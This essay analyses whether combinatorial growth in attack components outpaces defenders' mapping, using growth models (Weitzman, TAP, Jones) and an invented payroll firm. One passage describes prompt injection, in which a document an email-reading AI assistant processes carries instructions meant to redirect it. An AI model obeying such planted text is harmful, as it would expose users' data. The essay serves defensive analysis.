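# Does recombinant innovation make the attack surface grow faster than defenders can map it?

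## What exactly is being compared?

Recombinant innovation means making new ideas by combining old ones. A plant breeder, for example, can cross two varieties to get a third, then cross the third with others. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Attacks on computer systems often combine existing parts too, such as a leaked password, a careless setting and a software flaw. The number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of parts. This raises the worry that attackers, using AI to search, will find working combinations faster than defenders can list, test and block them.

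Whether the worry is sound depends a good deal on what one counts.

### A company with 20 components

Take an invented payroll firm. It stores the bank details of several thousand people, and a thief wants a copy. Suppose there are exactly 20 things the thief could make use of. Each is a *component*, a single part an attack can use, such as a software flaw, a stolen credential, a technique or a piece of knowledge. Six of them matter here:

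- a flaw in the public website that lets a visitor run commands on the web server
- the payroll database's password, saved in a file that the web server and every staff computer can read
- a staff password that leaked from an unrelated shop, and that its owner also uses at work
- a remote-login page that asks for a password and nothing else
- a forged email that seems to come from the finance director
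- the name of the clerk who exports the payroll file each month

The other 14 are things like an office printer with old software, or the guest wifi password on a poster in reception.

Twenty components make 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 triples. Each component is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets, counting the empty one. Most of them don't help the thief. For example, combining the printer, the wifi password and the clerk's name doesn't get anyone closer to the bank details.

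Three sets do work. The thief can break into the web server through the website flaw, read the saved password and copy the database. The thief can also log in remotely with the leaked staff password, read the same saved password and copy the database. Or the thief can send the clerk the forged email, ask for this month's file and wait for the attachment.

A *combination* is a set of components used together, and a *chain* is a combination whose steps must work in order, as in the break-in through the website. If a different order counts as a different attack, the 1,140 triples become 6,840. *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks* (Janse van Rensburg, 2018) describes real attackers combining vulnerabilities that look inconsequential into damaging attacks. *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes a two-step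 case (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about). Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off process with few privileges, so attackers try to combine a bug in the code that displays pages with a second bug in the sandbox.

A *viable combination* is one that would achieve an attacker's aim in the real world without taking more money or effort than the attacker can spare. Suppose an attacker could also reach the database through the old printer, but it would take an expert three months. That route is not viable for a thief hoping to make a few thousand dollars. It becomes viable if an AI system can do the work in an afternoon, even though nothing at the firm has changed.

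A combination should count as a working attack only if every part of it is needed, and the firm has three of those. The website flaw and the saved password make one. Adding the guest wifi password makes a larger set that still contains a working attack, but the wifi password contributes nothing. If such larger sets counted too, the total would be 507,904 of the firm's 1,048,576 sets, about 48%, and viable combinations would seem to explode along with the number of possible sets.

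### Flaws, surfaces and maps

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is a working way of using it, such as a short program that sends the website the request that triggers the flaw. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability somewhat more narrowly in its *Terminology*, as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The programme gives each disclosed flaw an identifier, and "a *CVE*" means a flaw with such a number, as OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains. Each CVE therefore records a single component rather than a combination. Much of what the thief used at the payroll firm, the reused password and the obliging clerk, would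 never get a number.

*Attack surface* is harder to define. The *attack surface* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as "the set of points on the boundary of a system" where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. By that definition, the payroll firm's attack surface consists of the website, the login page and the clerk's inbox. The paper *attack surface definitions* collects several conflicting senses used by researchers, one of which is a list of features such as open sockets (points where a program listens for network traffic).

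Here the attack surface means all the viable combinations open against a system or a society at a given time. Entry points tend to appear one at a time, as a firm adds systems, but several combinations can become viable at once. An argument that starts with entry points and ends with combinations has therefore changed its subject. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use the term in nearly the same sense. They write X for the attacks a system currently admits and D for those its defence works against, so the danger lies in the attacks that are in X but not in D.

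*Mapping* is finding and recording the ways someone could attack a system. It doesn't include repair, and a firm can know about a hole for a year and leave it open. One common method is *red teaming*, or testing a system by acting as its attacker, with the owner's permission. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) treat imitating a real adversary as the defining feature of red teaming. They therefore object to teams that test only the AI in a product or only the ordinary software around it, because attackers target the weakest part of the product.

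*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of possible attacks that testing has reached. If the payroll firm's red team tries all 190 pairs, its coverage of pairs is 100%, but it has still missed the remote-login attack, which takes three parts. To say it has found two thirds of its viable attacks, the firm must know that there are three in total, and nobody knows that total outside an invented example.

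### Four quantities

Loose statements of the worry mix up four different numbers. Suppose the payroll firm's red team, which isn't allowed to deceive staff, finds the two attacks that use the saved password. The firm stops both by deleting the file and changing the password. Meanwhile, one thief has thought of the forged email.

| Quantity | At the payroll firm | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 1,048,576 | Any new component |
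| Viable combinations, before repairs | 3 | A new component that connects to others, or a fall in the cost of attacking |
| Viable combinations that attackers have found | 1 | More or better searching |
| Viable combinations that defenders have mapped or repaired | 2 mapped, 2 repaired | Testing, for the map; staff time and an available fix, for repair |

The defenders have found two attacks and the thief only one, but the thief still steals the bank details because the defenders missed that attack. Comparing totals therefore does not settle who wins. *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly sorts flaws into latent, known to attackers, known to defenders, and repaired. On this account, a flaw exists before anyone discovers it, and discovery changes who knows about it.

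Suppose the firm buys a 21st component, a meeting-room display with a factory password, and puts it on its own separate network. The number of possible combinations doubles to 2,097,152, but the number of viable ones stays the same. If the firm instead buys an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can query the payroll database, that one purchase may open several attacks, because every channel through which an outsider can get text to the assistant becomes a possible first step. Majumdar and Chavan use a similar example, in which a document that an assistant reads contains instructions meant to redirect it, so that even a harmless request from the user exposes the system. The number of viable combinations can therefore grow quickly, but its growth depends on how the new component connects to the old ones, which the doubling of possible combinations doesn't show.

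Ordinary software failures offer some evidence that the number of combinations that matter can stay small while the number of possible ones grows rapidly. In studies between 1999 and 2004, NIST researchers looked at how many conditions had to hold at once before a program failed. Most failures needed one or two, and progressively fewer needed three or more, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. Failures that need more than six have not turned up since, according to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a page last updated in 2025. If the same limit held for the payroll firm, its testers would only need to consider the 60,459 sets of one to six components, under 6% of the total. The comparison is loose, because these failures were accidents, and an attacker who stood to gain from a seven-part failure might try to cause one.

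### Three claims

The *strong claim* is that viable attacks outgrow any mapping defenders could feasibly do, whatever tools they get. The *weak claim* is only that viable attacks outgrow defenders' current mapping capacity. The *denial* is that defenders never need a full list of attacks, because they can work on components and on barriers that each block many attack routes.

The Cloud Security Alliance comes close to the strong claim. In its model, the attacker has a bounded search, while the defender inherits a "combinatorial complexity problem" because every meaningful path to every meaningful target needs some attention. But the paper also acknowledges that paths share parts, so one measure can remove many of them, and that the mathematics may favour defenders in time. Its position is therefore some way short of the strong claim's "any feasible mapping". In the literature on catastrophic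 risk, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) repeats the familiar argument that an adversary needs only one overlooked vulnerability while defenders must patch every one. This is fair, especially for the old infrastructure it discusses, but it concerns the consequences of leaving a gap, not whether the gap is widening, and would apply equally to a firm whose attack surface never changed.

Better evidence for the strong claim would be a system whose owners keep increasing their effort, use the best tools available, and still fall further behind in mapping its attack surface. Most of the new attacks would have to combine parts that are harmless alone, so that no single repair removes many of them. Sinha and colleagues note that safe components can make a vulnerable system when they interact. Independent teams searching the system would also keep finding mostly different attacks, which would suggest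 that many more remained.

The weak claim has more support. Mozilla grants that the attack surface of software like Firefox, though finite, was too large to defend comprehensively with earlier tools. Better tools may not be enough. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that running the most capable AI across a whole attack surface may cost more than defenders can afford, while an attacker can pay to aim it at one portion. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that since April, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. By mid-November the year's disclosed vulnerabilities had passed 100,000.

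That last piece of evidence describes a shortage of repair, whereas the weak claim is about mapping, which has, if anything, run ahead of repair. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models discovery and patching with separate rates, because speeding up one does not make up for the other if the other cannot keep pace with the attackers. If the weak claim is right, giving testers more hours or a better model should reduce the share of attacks they have missed. Under the strong claim, that share would not fall for long. The difference also matters in practice. Hendrix and Faler quote Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a vulnerability-response official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who complained that talk which makes the problem sound "unsolvable" makes it harder to act.

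Mozilla also gives the plainest denial that the attack surface is outgrowing defenders' ability to map it. After an early version of Claude Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities, which the company fixed in a single Firefox release, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. This argument is about components, since removing the bugs also removes the chains made from them, just as removing one file eliminated two attacks on the payroll firm. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that the technology favours defenders (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*), assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Mozilla raises a larger reservation in a footnote, where it says that as AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human comprehension, and the complexity of bugs may rise faster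 than the ability to discover them.

Some flaws have no patch. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. For such flaws, the denial has to rest on barriers, and Lohn (2026) makes the case for them in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. In his model, which he calls a simplification, a few more independent layers of defence offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. The strongest evidence for the denial would be a fall in successful attacks as defenders repair components and add layers, without anyone having listed the combinations. It would also support the denial if investigators of real break-ins kept finding the same few components.

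A rising count of CVEs alone isn't evidence for any of the three over the others, because it could result from more flaws or from more searching for existing ones.

The weak claim could also be true this year and the denial true in ten years. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in simple models that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first because they can exploit gaps in the defense, and defenders gain later, once they begin to saturate the attack surface.

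No single established literature answers the question. Growth economists have worked out how ideas multiply, but in Weitzman's model no one tries to stop the new ideas from working. Computer security does consider an opponent and has a long record of flaws, but that record covers individual components. Writers on catastrophic risk study whole societies and rare disasters, and they borrow the term "offence-defence balance" from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that the term refers there to what each side must invest to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that international security scholars had not adequately studied how that balance changes as investment grows.

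## How fast does the number of possible combinations grow?

In Weitzman's model, researchers pair existing ideas, and some pairs yield a new idea that can itself be paired with others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts Weitzman's own example, Thomas Edison's search for a lightbulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of the bulb before one worked, and other people could then use the bulb to make desk lamps and headlights.

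A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs. Nobody needs to test the same pair twice, so the untested pairs in round t are those in the present stock minus those in the stock one round earlier. If a fixed share p of the untested pairs works, then:

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + p × [Aₜ(Aₜ − 1)/2 − Aₜ₋₁(Aₜ₋₁ − 1)/2]

The essay's example starts with 100 ideas and sets p at 1%, on the grounds that most pairs are like chicken ice cream. In the first round all 4,950 pairs are untested. Rounding down each time, the next rounds go like this:

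| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

For the first three rounds, the stock of ideas grows by 40 to 50% a round, which looks like steady growth. In round six, the new ideas outnumber all the earlier ones by eight to one.

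### Somebody has to test the pairs

Suppose each test costs $1 million and a round lasts a year. US GDP in 2020 was $21 trillion, enough to pay for 21 million tests. Round six would cost about 7% of that GDP. Round seven would cost more than seven times that GDP, so most of its pairs would go untested.

Weitzman's main conclusion is that long-run growth depends less on generating ideas than on the ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Once researchers have more pairs than they can test, adding pairs doesn't speed them up, because their pace depends on what they can spend. Growth settles at a steady exponential rate if p stays constant and each new idea brings in enough income to pay for a fixed number of further tests. Growth can stop altogether if ideas get harder to combine, or accelerate without limit if they get easier to combine.

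An attacker's budget also limits how many combinations they can test. If the 17,591 ideas of round seven are components in a very large network, an attacker who can afford 5,000 tests can try about 0.003% of the untested pairs, and a defender with a hundred times the budget can try 0.3%. Doubling the number of possible pairs wouldn't help the attacker, who already has far more than 5,000 to choose from. So rapid growth in possible combinations does not by itself produce rapid growth in attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the attacker's search as bounded and leaves the defender with the whole combinatorial problem, but it needs some further reason why the two sides differ.

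The thief can stop at the first success. If 1% of pairs work, a thief who picks pairs at random needs about 100 tests to find one, whether in round one or round seven. A defender who wants to find every working pair has to test all 153 million. On that assumption, Weitzman's limit restricts how many attacks the thief can find but hardly affects whether the thief finds any.

If the number of working pairs stays at 49 while the network grows, the first success takes about 3.1 million tests on average, and a thief with 5,000 tests has roughly one chance in 600. The result depends on p, which Weitzman's recursion takes as given. Later economists have tried other assumptions. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, lets combinations vary in quality, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that the ability to search weakens as the possibilities multiply.

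### The adjacent possible

In Weitzman's model, researchers combine ideas deliberately and two at a time. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators dropped both restrictions. They start from what Kauffman calls the *adjacent possible*, the new things that could arise next, given what exists now. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) gives the example of the Space Shuttle, which could not have arisen before anyone had developed rocketry.

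The adjacent possible changes whenever somebody makes something new. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a moving boundary and treats the hard empirical problem as predicting which combinations on that boundary people will actually make. The payroll firm would move its own boundary by buying the AI assistant.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the idea into an equation, now known as the TAP equation (for "theory of the adjacent possible"). Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as:

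Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), adding up over i = 2, 3, …, Mₜ

The symbols mean the following:

- Mₜ is the number of items that exist at step t. They can be tools, ideas or, for present purposes, components of attacks.
- μ is the share of existing items that disappear in each step.
- i is the number of items that go into a combination.
- C(Mₜ, i) is the number of different sets of i items that one can choose from Mₜ.
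- αᵢ is the share of those sets that yield a new item in one step. It normally falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to get working.

Suppose there are two items at the start, every combination succeeds (αᵢ = 1) and nothing disappears (μ = 0). Two items make one pair, for a total of three items after the first step. Those three make three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. Seven items make 120 sets of two or more, for a total of 127. After the next step, the total is about 10³⁸.

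Part of this growth is double counting, because the equation generates the same combinations again at every step. When Cortês and colleagues subtract the repeats, the sequence still grows extremely fast: 2, 3, 6, 59 and then 6 × 10¹⁷.

Real inventors fail most of the time, and with a lower success rate the curve starts with a long flat stretch. If we start with the same two items but only 1% of combinations succeed in each step, the single possible pair adds 0.01 to the total per step. At that rate, a third item would take 100 steps. But each new item at least doubles the number of available combinations, because it can replace an old item in any of them. The fourth item therefore takes at most 50 steps, the fifth at most 25, and so on, so the waits add up to at most 200 steps. Cortês and colleagues calculated that the total passed ten billion at step 85. When they started from ten items,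 it passed ten billion in four steps.

The shrinking waits also explain the *finite-time divergence* in these models, in which the number of items becomes infinite on a definite date. If time is continuous, infinitely many waits can fit into a finite period, provided they shrink fast enough. This cannot happen in a model that moves in steps, because each step adds a finite number of items. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) stress that the infinity comes from replacing steps with continuous time, and that one can run the stepwise version past the supposed date. An attacker also needs some minimum time for each attempt, so the infinity is not a forecast.

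The suddenness is more serious. Cortês and colleagues tried a version of the model in which people also improve single items, at a much higher rate than they combine them. The flat stretch then becomes ordinary exponential growth, which gives almost no sign of the coming break. If attacks followed this model, a defender watching a steady trend would learn very little about when it would end.

### What the explosion depends on

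Steel and colleagues proved that in continuous time, combining items in pairs is enough to cause the explosion, even without larger combinations. If there are two items to start with, and each pair yields a new item once per unit of time on average, the expected waits for the third, fourth, fifth and sixth items are 1, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10, and the whole infinite series adds up to 2. In their simulation, which started with ten items and allowed combinations of at most four, the total took about 250 time units to take off, compared with a predicted 242 with no cap on combination size.

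The number of possible combinations at any given moment depends heavily on how many components each one can contain. If only pairs can succeed, the earlier sequence of 2, 3, 7, 127, 10³⁸ becomes 2, 3, 6, 21, 231. If the payroll firm doubles its components from 20 to 40, the number of possible sets grows from about a million to 1.1 trillion. But the number of sets with at most six components, the most NIST has seen a software failure require, grows from 60,459 to about 4.6 million. The number with at most three grows from 1,350 to 10,700. If real attacks need only a few components each, the familiar claim that every new component doubles the possibilities greatly exaggerates the problem.

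Defenders also remove components, by repairing flaws and changing passwords, and μ can represent this. In the run with two items and a 1% success rate, Cortês and colleagues find a dividing line at a loss of 0.5% per step, below which removal only delays the explosion. Losing 0.1% per step delays it from step 85 to step 94, and losing 0.49% delays it to step 327. At a loss of 1%, the explosion never comes and the items die out. Steel and colleagues similarly proved that in their random version the stock must eventually either explode or vanish. In ten simulated runs with identical settings, seven exploded and three died out.

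The model removes items at a fixed rate, regardless of how useful they are. Taken literally, it would mean that steady patching either stops the growth in combinations or only delays it. Defenders can do better by targeting useful items, as the payroll firm did when it deleted the one file that two of the three attacks relied on.

*On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) models obsolescence by making inventions less useful for new combinations as they age. An invention's age is the number of inventions that have come after it, so faster growth makes everything go out of date sooner. In one version, the chance of reusing an invention is proportional to its age raised to the power −γ. If each new invention needs k old ones, the explosion still happens when k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). When inventions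 combine in pairs, this condition holds for any γ below one half.

In the other version, usefulness decays exponentially and there is no explosion. Only a roughly fixed number of recent inventions are usable at any time, so the number of usable pairs stops growing and new inventions arrive at a constant rate.

Which version fits attacks better probably depends on the component. An exploit for last year's browser loses its value once nearly everyone has updated, but a flaw in an office printer can stay usable for a decade because people rarely think to replace the printer.

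More basically, all of these explosions happen only if successful combinations go back into the stock as new components. Some attacks do help with later ones. A thief who breaks into one company may get passwords that work at another, and a working exploit can become a tool that other people use. But many attacks end once the attacker has the money. Where nothing goes back into the stock, the number of possible combinations grows only as fast as people add components in other ways, such as installing software or hiring staff.

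### How well do the models fit history?

Koppl and colleagues offer their equation as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Incomes stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose sharply, and the equation produces that pattern without a special cause at the moment the rise began. They match it to world output from AD 1 to 2015.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Koppl and colleagues chose the model's nine parameter values so that the curve would fit reasonably well. They took population from historical estimates instead of predicting it. They set the number of distinct kinds of goods in AD 1 at 50 in some runs and 88 in another, and neither figure comes from a count. So the exercise shows only that recombination could have produced the curve. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that a standard model could produce it too, if developments such as mass production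 and long-distance transport had raised the rate of innovation over a century or two. The last hundred years are also a problem for the theory, because a combinatorial model without a processing limit predicts that growth in income per person would accelerate. That growth has been remarkably steady, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out.

Bellina and colleagues fit the theory to more kinds of data, but they use a different form of the equation each time. For a list of milestones running from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, they let any number of items combine. For world population, they allow only pairs, since people reproduce in pairs. For world output, growth depends on output multiplied by population. For US patents, they replace time with the number of technology codes in use, which removes the infinity. Each choice is sensible on its own, but a theory that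 can take so many forms will fit many curves, so its success with any one of them is weak evidence for the theory.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the pairs-only curve to 24 estimates of past population and found that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was about five and a half years either way. On such a curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. That meant a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive.

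The curve gave fairly accurate figures until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). It then failed because people chose to have fewer children, and the equation had no term for that. Three decades of good predictions had not shown that the mechanism would last.

Such a fit also cannot give a reliable date. Bellina and colleagues note that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have predicted the population singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have predicted it 30 years ahead. Economists have not settled even the direction of the effect. Teng, in a job-market paper at Yale, asks whether recombination sustains growth or slows it by crowding out fundamentally new ideas.

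### From possible attacks to working ones

The count does put an upper limit on the number of working attacks. The payroll firm's 20 components make over a million sets, but far fewer can be working attacks. A working attack, as counted here, includes only the components it needs, so none can contain another. By a theorem Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, the firm can therefore have at most 184,756 working attacks. If no attack needs more than three components, the limit drops to 1,140, compared with the three working attacks the firm has.

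An upper limit on the number of working combinations is useful when it is low. If each test costs a dollar, a firm with 20 components can try every set of up to three for $1,350, without knowing in advance how many will work. With 2,000 components there are over 1.3 billion triples, so the limit doesn't help the firm decide what to test. The limit also counts only combinations of listed components, so it leaves out any that involve a flaw nobody has found yet.

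Estimating the number of working attacks from the ceiling requires the success rate, αᵢ, which these models do not supply for attacks. Koppl and colleagues set their basic success probability at about 0.0006 because that value helped reproduce world output, so it does not indicate how often a leaked password and a careless setting together allow a break-in. The success rate can also change while the number of possible combinations stays the same, for example if AI made the route through the firm's old printer cheap enough to be viable.

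## How many combinations are useful, and what does AI change?

The growth models so far assume that each combination either succeeds or fails. Jones instead gives each combination a quality drawn at random and asks how good the best one is. The number of useful combinations then depends on how rare the very good ones are.

### The best of 2ᴺ recipes

Jones calls the parts ingredients and the combinations recipes. As with the payroll firm's components, N ingredients give K = 2ᴺ recipes. The economist Paul Romer used to discuss such numbers in seminars. According to a story Jones repeats, George Akerlof agreed at one seminar that the number was huge, but suggested that most of the combinations were "like chicken ice cream" and so not useful.

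Most combinations may well be useless, but that needn't matter, because someone who tries a million of them can use the best one and discard the rest.

The tail probability F̄(x) is the probability that a single recipe has a quality of at least x, so it shrinks as x rises. The quality of the best of the K recipes is Z. Jones proves that if the qualities are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the probability that K × F̄(Z) is at least m approaches e⁻ᵐ as K grows. This limiting distribution has an average of 1.

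The proof uses the level of quality that a single recipe reaches with probability m/K. The product is at least m only if none of the K recipes exceeds that level, which happens with probability (1 − m/K)ᴷ. This probability approaches e⁻ᵐ as K grows.

After K recipes, the next one has about a 1/K chance of beating the best so far. Jones compares this to the weather in Palo Alto. After K days of records, the chance that today is the hottest day yet is about 1/K, if the days are independent and the climate stays the same.

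Now suppose the tail is thin, meaning that very good draws are very rare. In an exponential distribution with rate 1, F̄(x) = e⁻ˣ, so each extra unit of quality divides the share of recipes that reach that level by about 2.72. Setting 2ᴺ × e⁻ᶻ equal to 1 gives Z = N × ln 2, or about 0.69 × N. Each new ingredient therefore doubles the number of recipes but adds only about 0.69 to the quality of the best one. With 20 ingredients the best recipe has a quality of about 13.9, and with 40 it has a quality of about 27.7, which is twice as good even though there are about a million times as many recipes.

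The result changes a lot with the shape of the tail. Here the "typical best" is the level that one recipe in K reaches:

| Distribution of quality | Typical best of 2²⁰ recipes | Typical best of 2⁴⁰ recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Exponential, with rate 1 | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is the normal above) | 117 | 1,150 |
| Pareto, with tail probability 1/x | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |

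Jones cares about this because earlier work by Samuel Kortum seemed to show that steady economic growth requires a thick Pareto tail. When researchers combine ingredients, a thin tail is enough. If the number of ingredients they have worked through grows by a steady percentage each year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

Patent counts offer an indirect test. A constant flow of improvements can sustain growth if the tail is thick, because each improvement is large on average, but their number has to keep rising if the tail is thin and each one is small. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which seemed to support a thick tail, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Jones takes the rise as evidence for thin tails, while granting that changes in patent law may have altered what counts as a patent. Patents also reflect ideas that people want to own and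 sell, so the tail for attacks could have a different shape.

### Attacks above a fixed bar

An economy benefits from the best recipe, but a thief needs only an attack that is good enough. So for attacks it makes more sense to set a threshold and count the combinations that meet it.

Jones does not discuss attacks, so this illustration uses invented numbers. Let quality be what a combination is worth to an attacker after costs, and let z be the quality at which it becomes viable. The expected number of viable combinations is K × F̄(z). With 20 components, an exponential tail of rate 1 and z = 10, that is 1,048,576 × 0.0000454, or about 48.

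A 21st component doubles the number of combinations that clear the bar to about 95. To get back to 48, the firm has to raise the bar by ln 2, or about 0.69. It might do this by asking for a second proof of identity at login, which makes every attack through the login page harder. With 40 components, the bar has to reach 23.9 to keep the number at 48, and about 50 million combinations clear it if the firm leaves it at 10.

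The same formula therefore implies that the best attack improves slowly, while the number of good-enough attacks doubles with every added component. A thin tail doesn't prevent the doubling, because K × F̄(z) doubles with K whatever F̄ is. But the tail does affect how far the defender has to raise the bar to offset it. If 48 combinations clear the bar at first, offsetting one more component requires raising the bar by about 4% with the normal distribution, 7% with the exponential and 18% with the lognormal. With the Pareto distribution in the table, the bar has to double for each added component.

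Attackers' costs matter just as much. If AI lowers the cost of every attack by 0.69 on this scale, the number of viable combinations doubles, even with no new components. A reduction of 2.3 would multiply that number by ten.

### Combinations that share parts

How much of this still holds if the draws aren't independent? They aren't at the payroll firm, where every set that contains both the website flaw and the saved password gets the thief in. If you know the quality of one such set, you can infer a lot about the quality of the others.

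Deleting the saved password stops two of the firm's three attacks, while getting rid of the office printer stops none. If the qualities were independent draws, it wouldn't matter which component the firm removed, because removing any one would eliminate half the viable combinations on average.

The expected number of sets above the bar is still 48 even if the draws are related, as long as each set has the same chance of clearing it, because averages add up either way. But related draws change how much the number varies between firms. Suppose the million sets come in 1,024 blocks of 1,024, and all the sets in a block share one quality because they rely on the same part. Then about 95% of firms have no viable attack, and the remaining 5% or so have at least 1,024 each. For those firms, removing the shared part would stop a whole block at once.

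Jones leaves correlated draws to later research, but suggests that the result for the best draw would probably still hold if the correlation fades quickly, since one can then treat each block of correlated draws as a single draw. The correlation seems unlikely to fade quickly for attacks that all rely on one administrator's password, because it extends to every set that contains the password.

A more serious weakness is that the doubling assumes sets containing the new component are as likely to meet the threshold as the old ones were. For example, the payroll firm's meeting-room display would add no attacks, but its AI assistant could more than double the number.

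Real counts of useful combinations are hard to find, but Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, provide some from cookery, using 56,498 recipes that draw on 381 ingredients. They calculated that a cook with a randomly chosen third of the ingredients could make, on average, 597 of the recipes, or about 1%.

Tripling the number of ingredients multiplies the number of recipes a cook can make by about 95 and the number of possible ingredient sets by about 3 × 10⁷⁶. Useful combinations grow much more slowly here because each recipe needs only a limited number of ingredients. A cook must have all of a dish's ingredients to make it, so tripling the ingredients multiplies two-ingredient recipes by about 9 and three-ingredient recipes by about 27.

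If attacks follow the same pattern, adding a 21st component raises the expected number of three-part attacks by about 17%, rather than 100%. That is still faster than the 5% growth in components. But cookbooks contain only recipes that somebody thought of and wrote down, so the true number of good dishes could grow faster.

The pattern also helps defenders who remove components. Removing two thirds of the ingredients at random leaves a third of the one-ingredient recipes but only about a twenty-seventh of the three-ingredient recipes. Removing unneeded components should therefore eliminate a larger share of long chains than short ones, even when defenders don't know which chains exist.

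The most useful ingredient changes as the kitchen grows. In the full kitchen, cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801. In the small kitchen, cocoa appears in more recipes than cayenne, because cocoa recipes need about 7 ingredients on average and cayenne recipes nearly 11. Fink and colleagues found few such reversals among the letters that make up English words, but many among the tools that make up software products. A defender who ranks components by the attacks they allow today may therefore give a low rank to one that matters a great deal after the next few purchases.

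### Access and prediction

Jones assumes that researchers evaluate every recipe, which is hard to reconcile with Weitzman's point that testing capacity limits growth. Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, since a cook can reject chicken ice cream without making any. Similarly, chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves and still often find the one a computer would choose.

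An attacker with that kind of judgement could succeed with far fewer tests. AI might supply that judgement, as well as knowledge the attacker lacks. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) treats these as separate effects. Its example of access to knowledge is BenchSci, which searches scientific papers for compounds that work in experiments. Its example of prediction is Atomwise, which predicts which molecules could make useful drugs.

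In their model the world contains A pieces of knowledge, and a single researcher can reach A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If A is 10,000 and φ is 0.5, the researcher can reach 100 pieces, or 1% of the total. If A grows to a million, the researcher can reach 1,000 pieces, but that is only 0.1%. The researcher can make 2^(A^φ) combinations from the pieces within reach, and in each period discovers:

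β × [(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1] / θ

Here the constant β sets the overall scale, and θ describes how well the researcher turns extra combinations into extra discoveries. When there are many combinations, 1% more of them yields about θ% more discoveries. As θ falls to zero, the formula becomes β × ln 2 × A^φ, so discoveries rise only in proportion to the knowledge within reach. Discoveries then depend on the logarithm of the number of combinations, as in Jones's exponential case, where doubling the number of recipes improves the best one by a fixed amount.

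If AI raises φ from 0.50 to 0.55 when A is 10,000, the researcher can reach about 158 pieces of knowledge instead of 100. The number of possible combinations then rises by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. If θ is zero, discoveries rise by 58%.

If θ is above zero, the gain is much larger. The numbers below are discoveries per researcher, in units of β:

| θ | φ = 0.50 | φ = 0.55 | Gain from better access |
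|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 110 | 1.6 times |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| 0.05 | 620 | 4,840 | 7.8 times |
| 0.10 | 10,230 | 590,000 | 58 times |

An AI system could raise φ for a thief who only knows about websites by explaining how payroll departments work. It could raise θ by predicting which of the resulting combinations are worth trying. Judging by the table, raising both could have a far larger effect than raising either alone.

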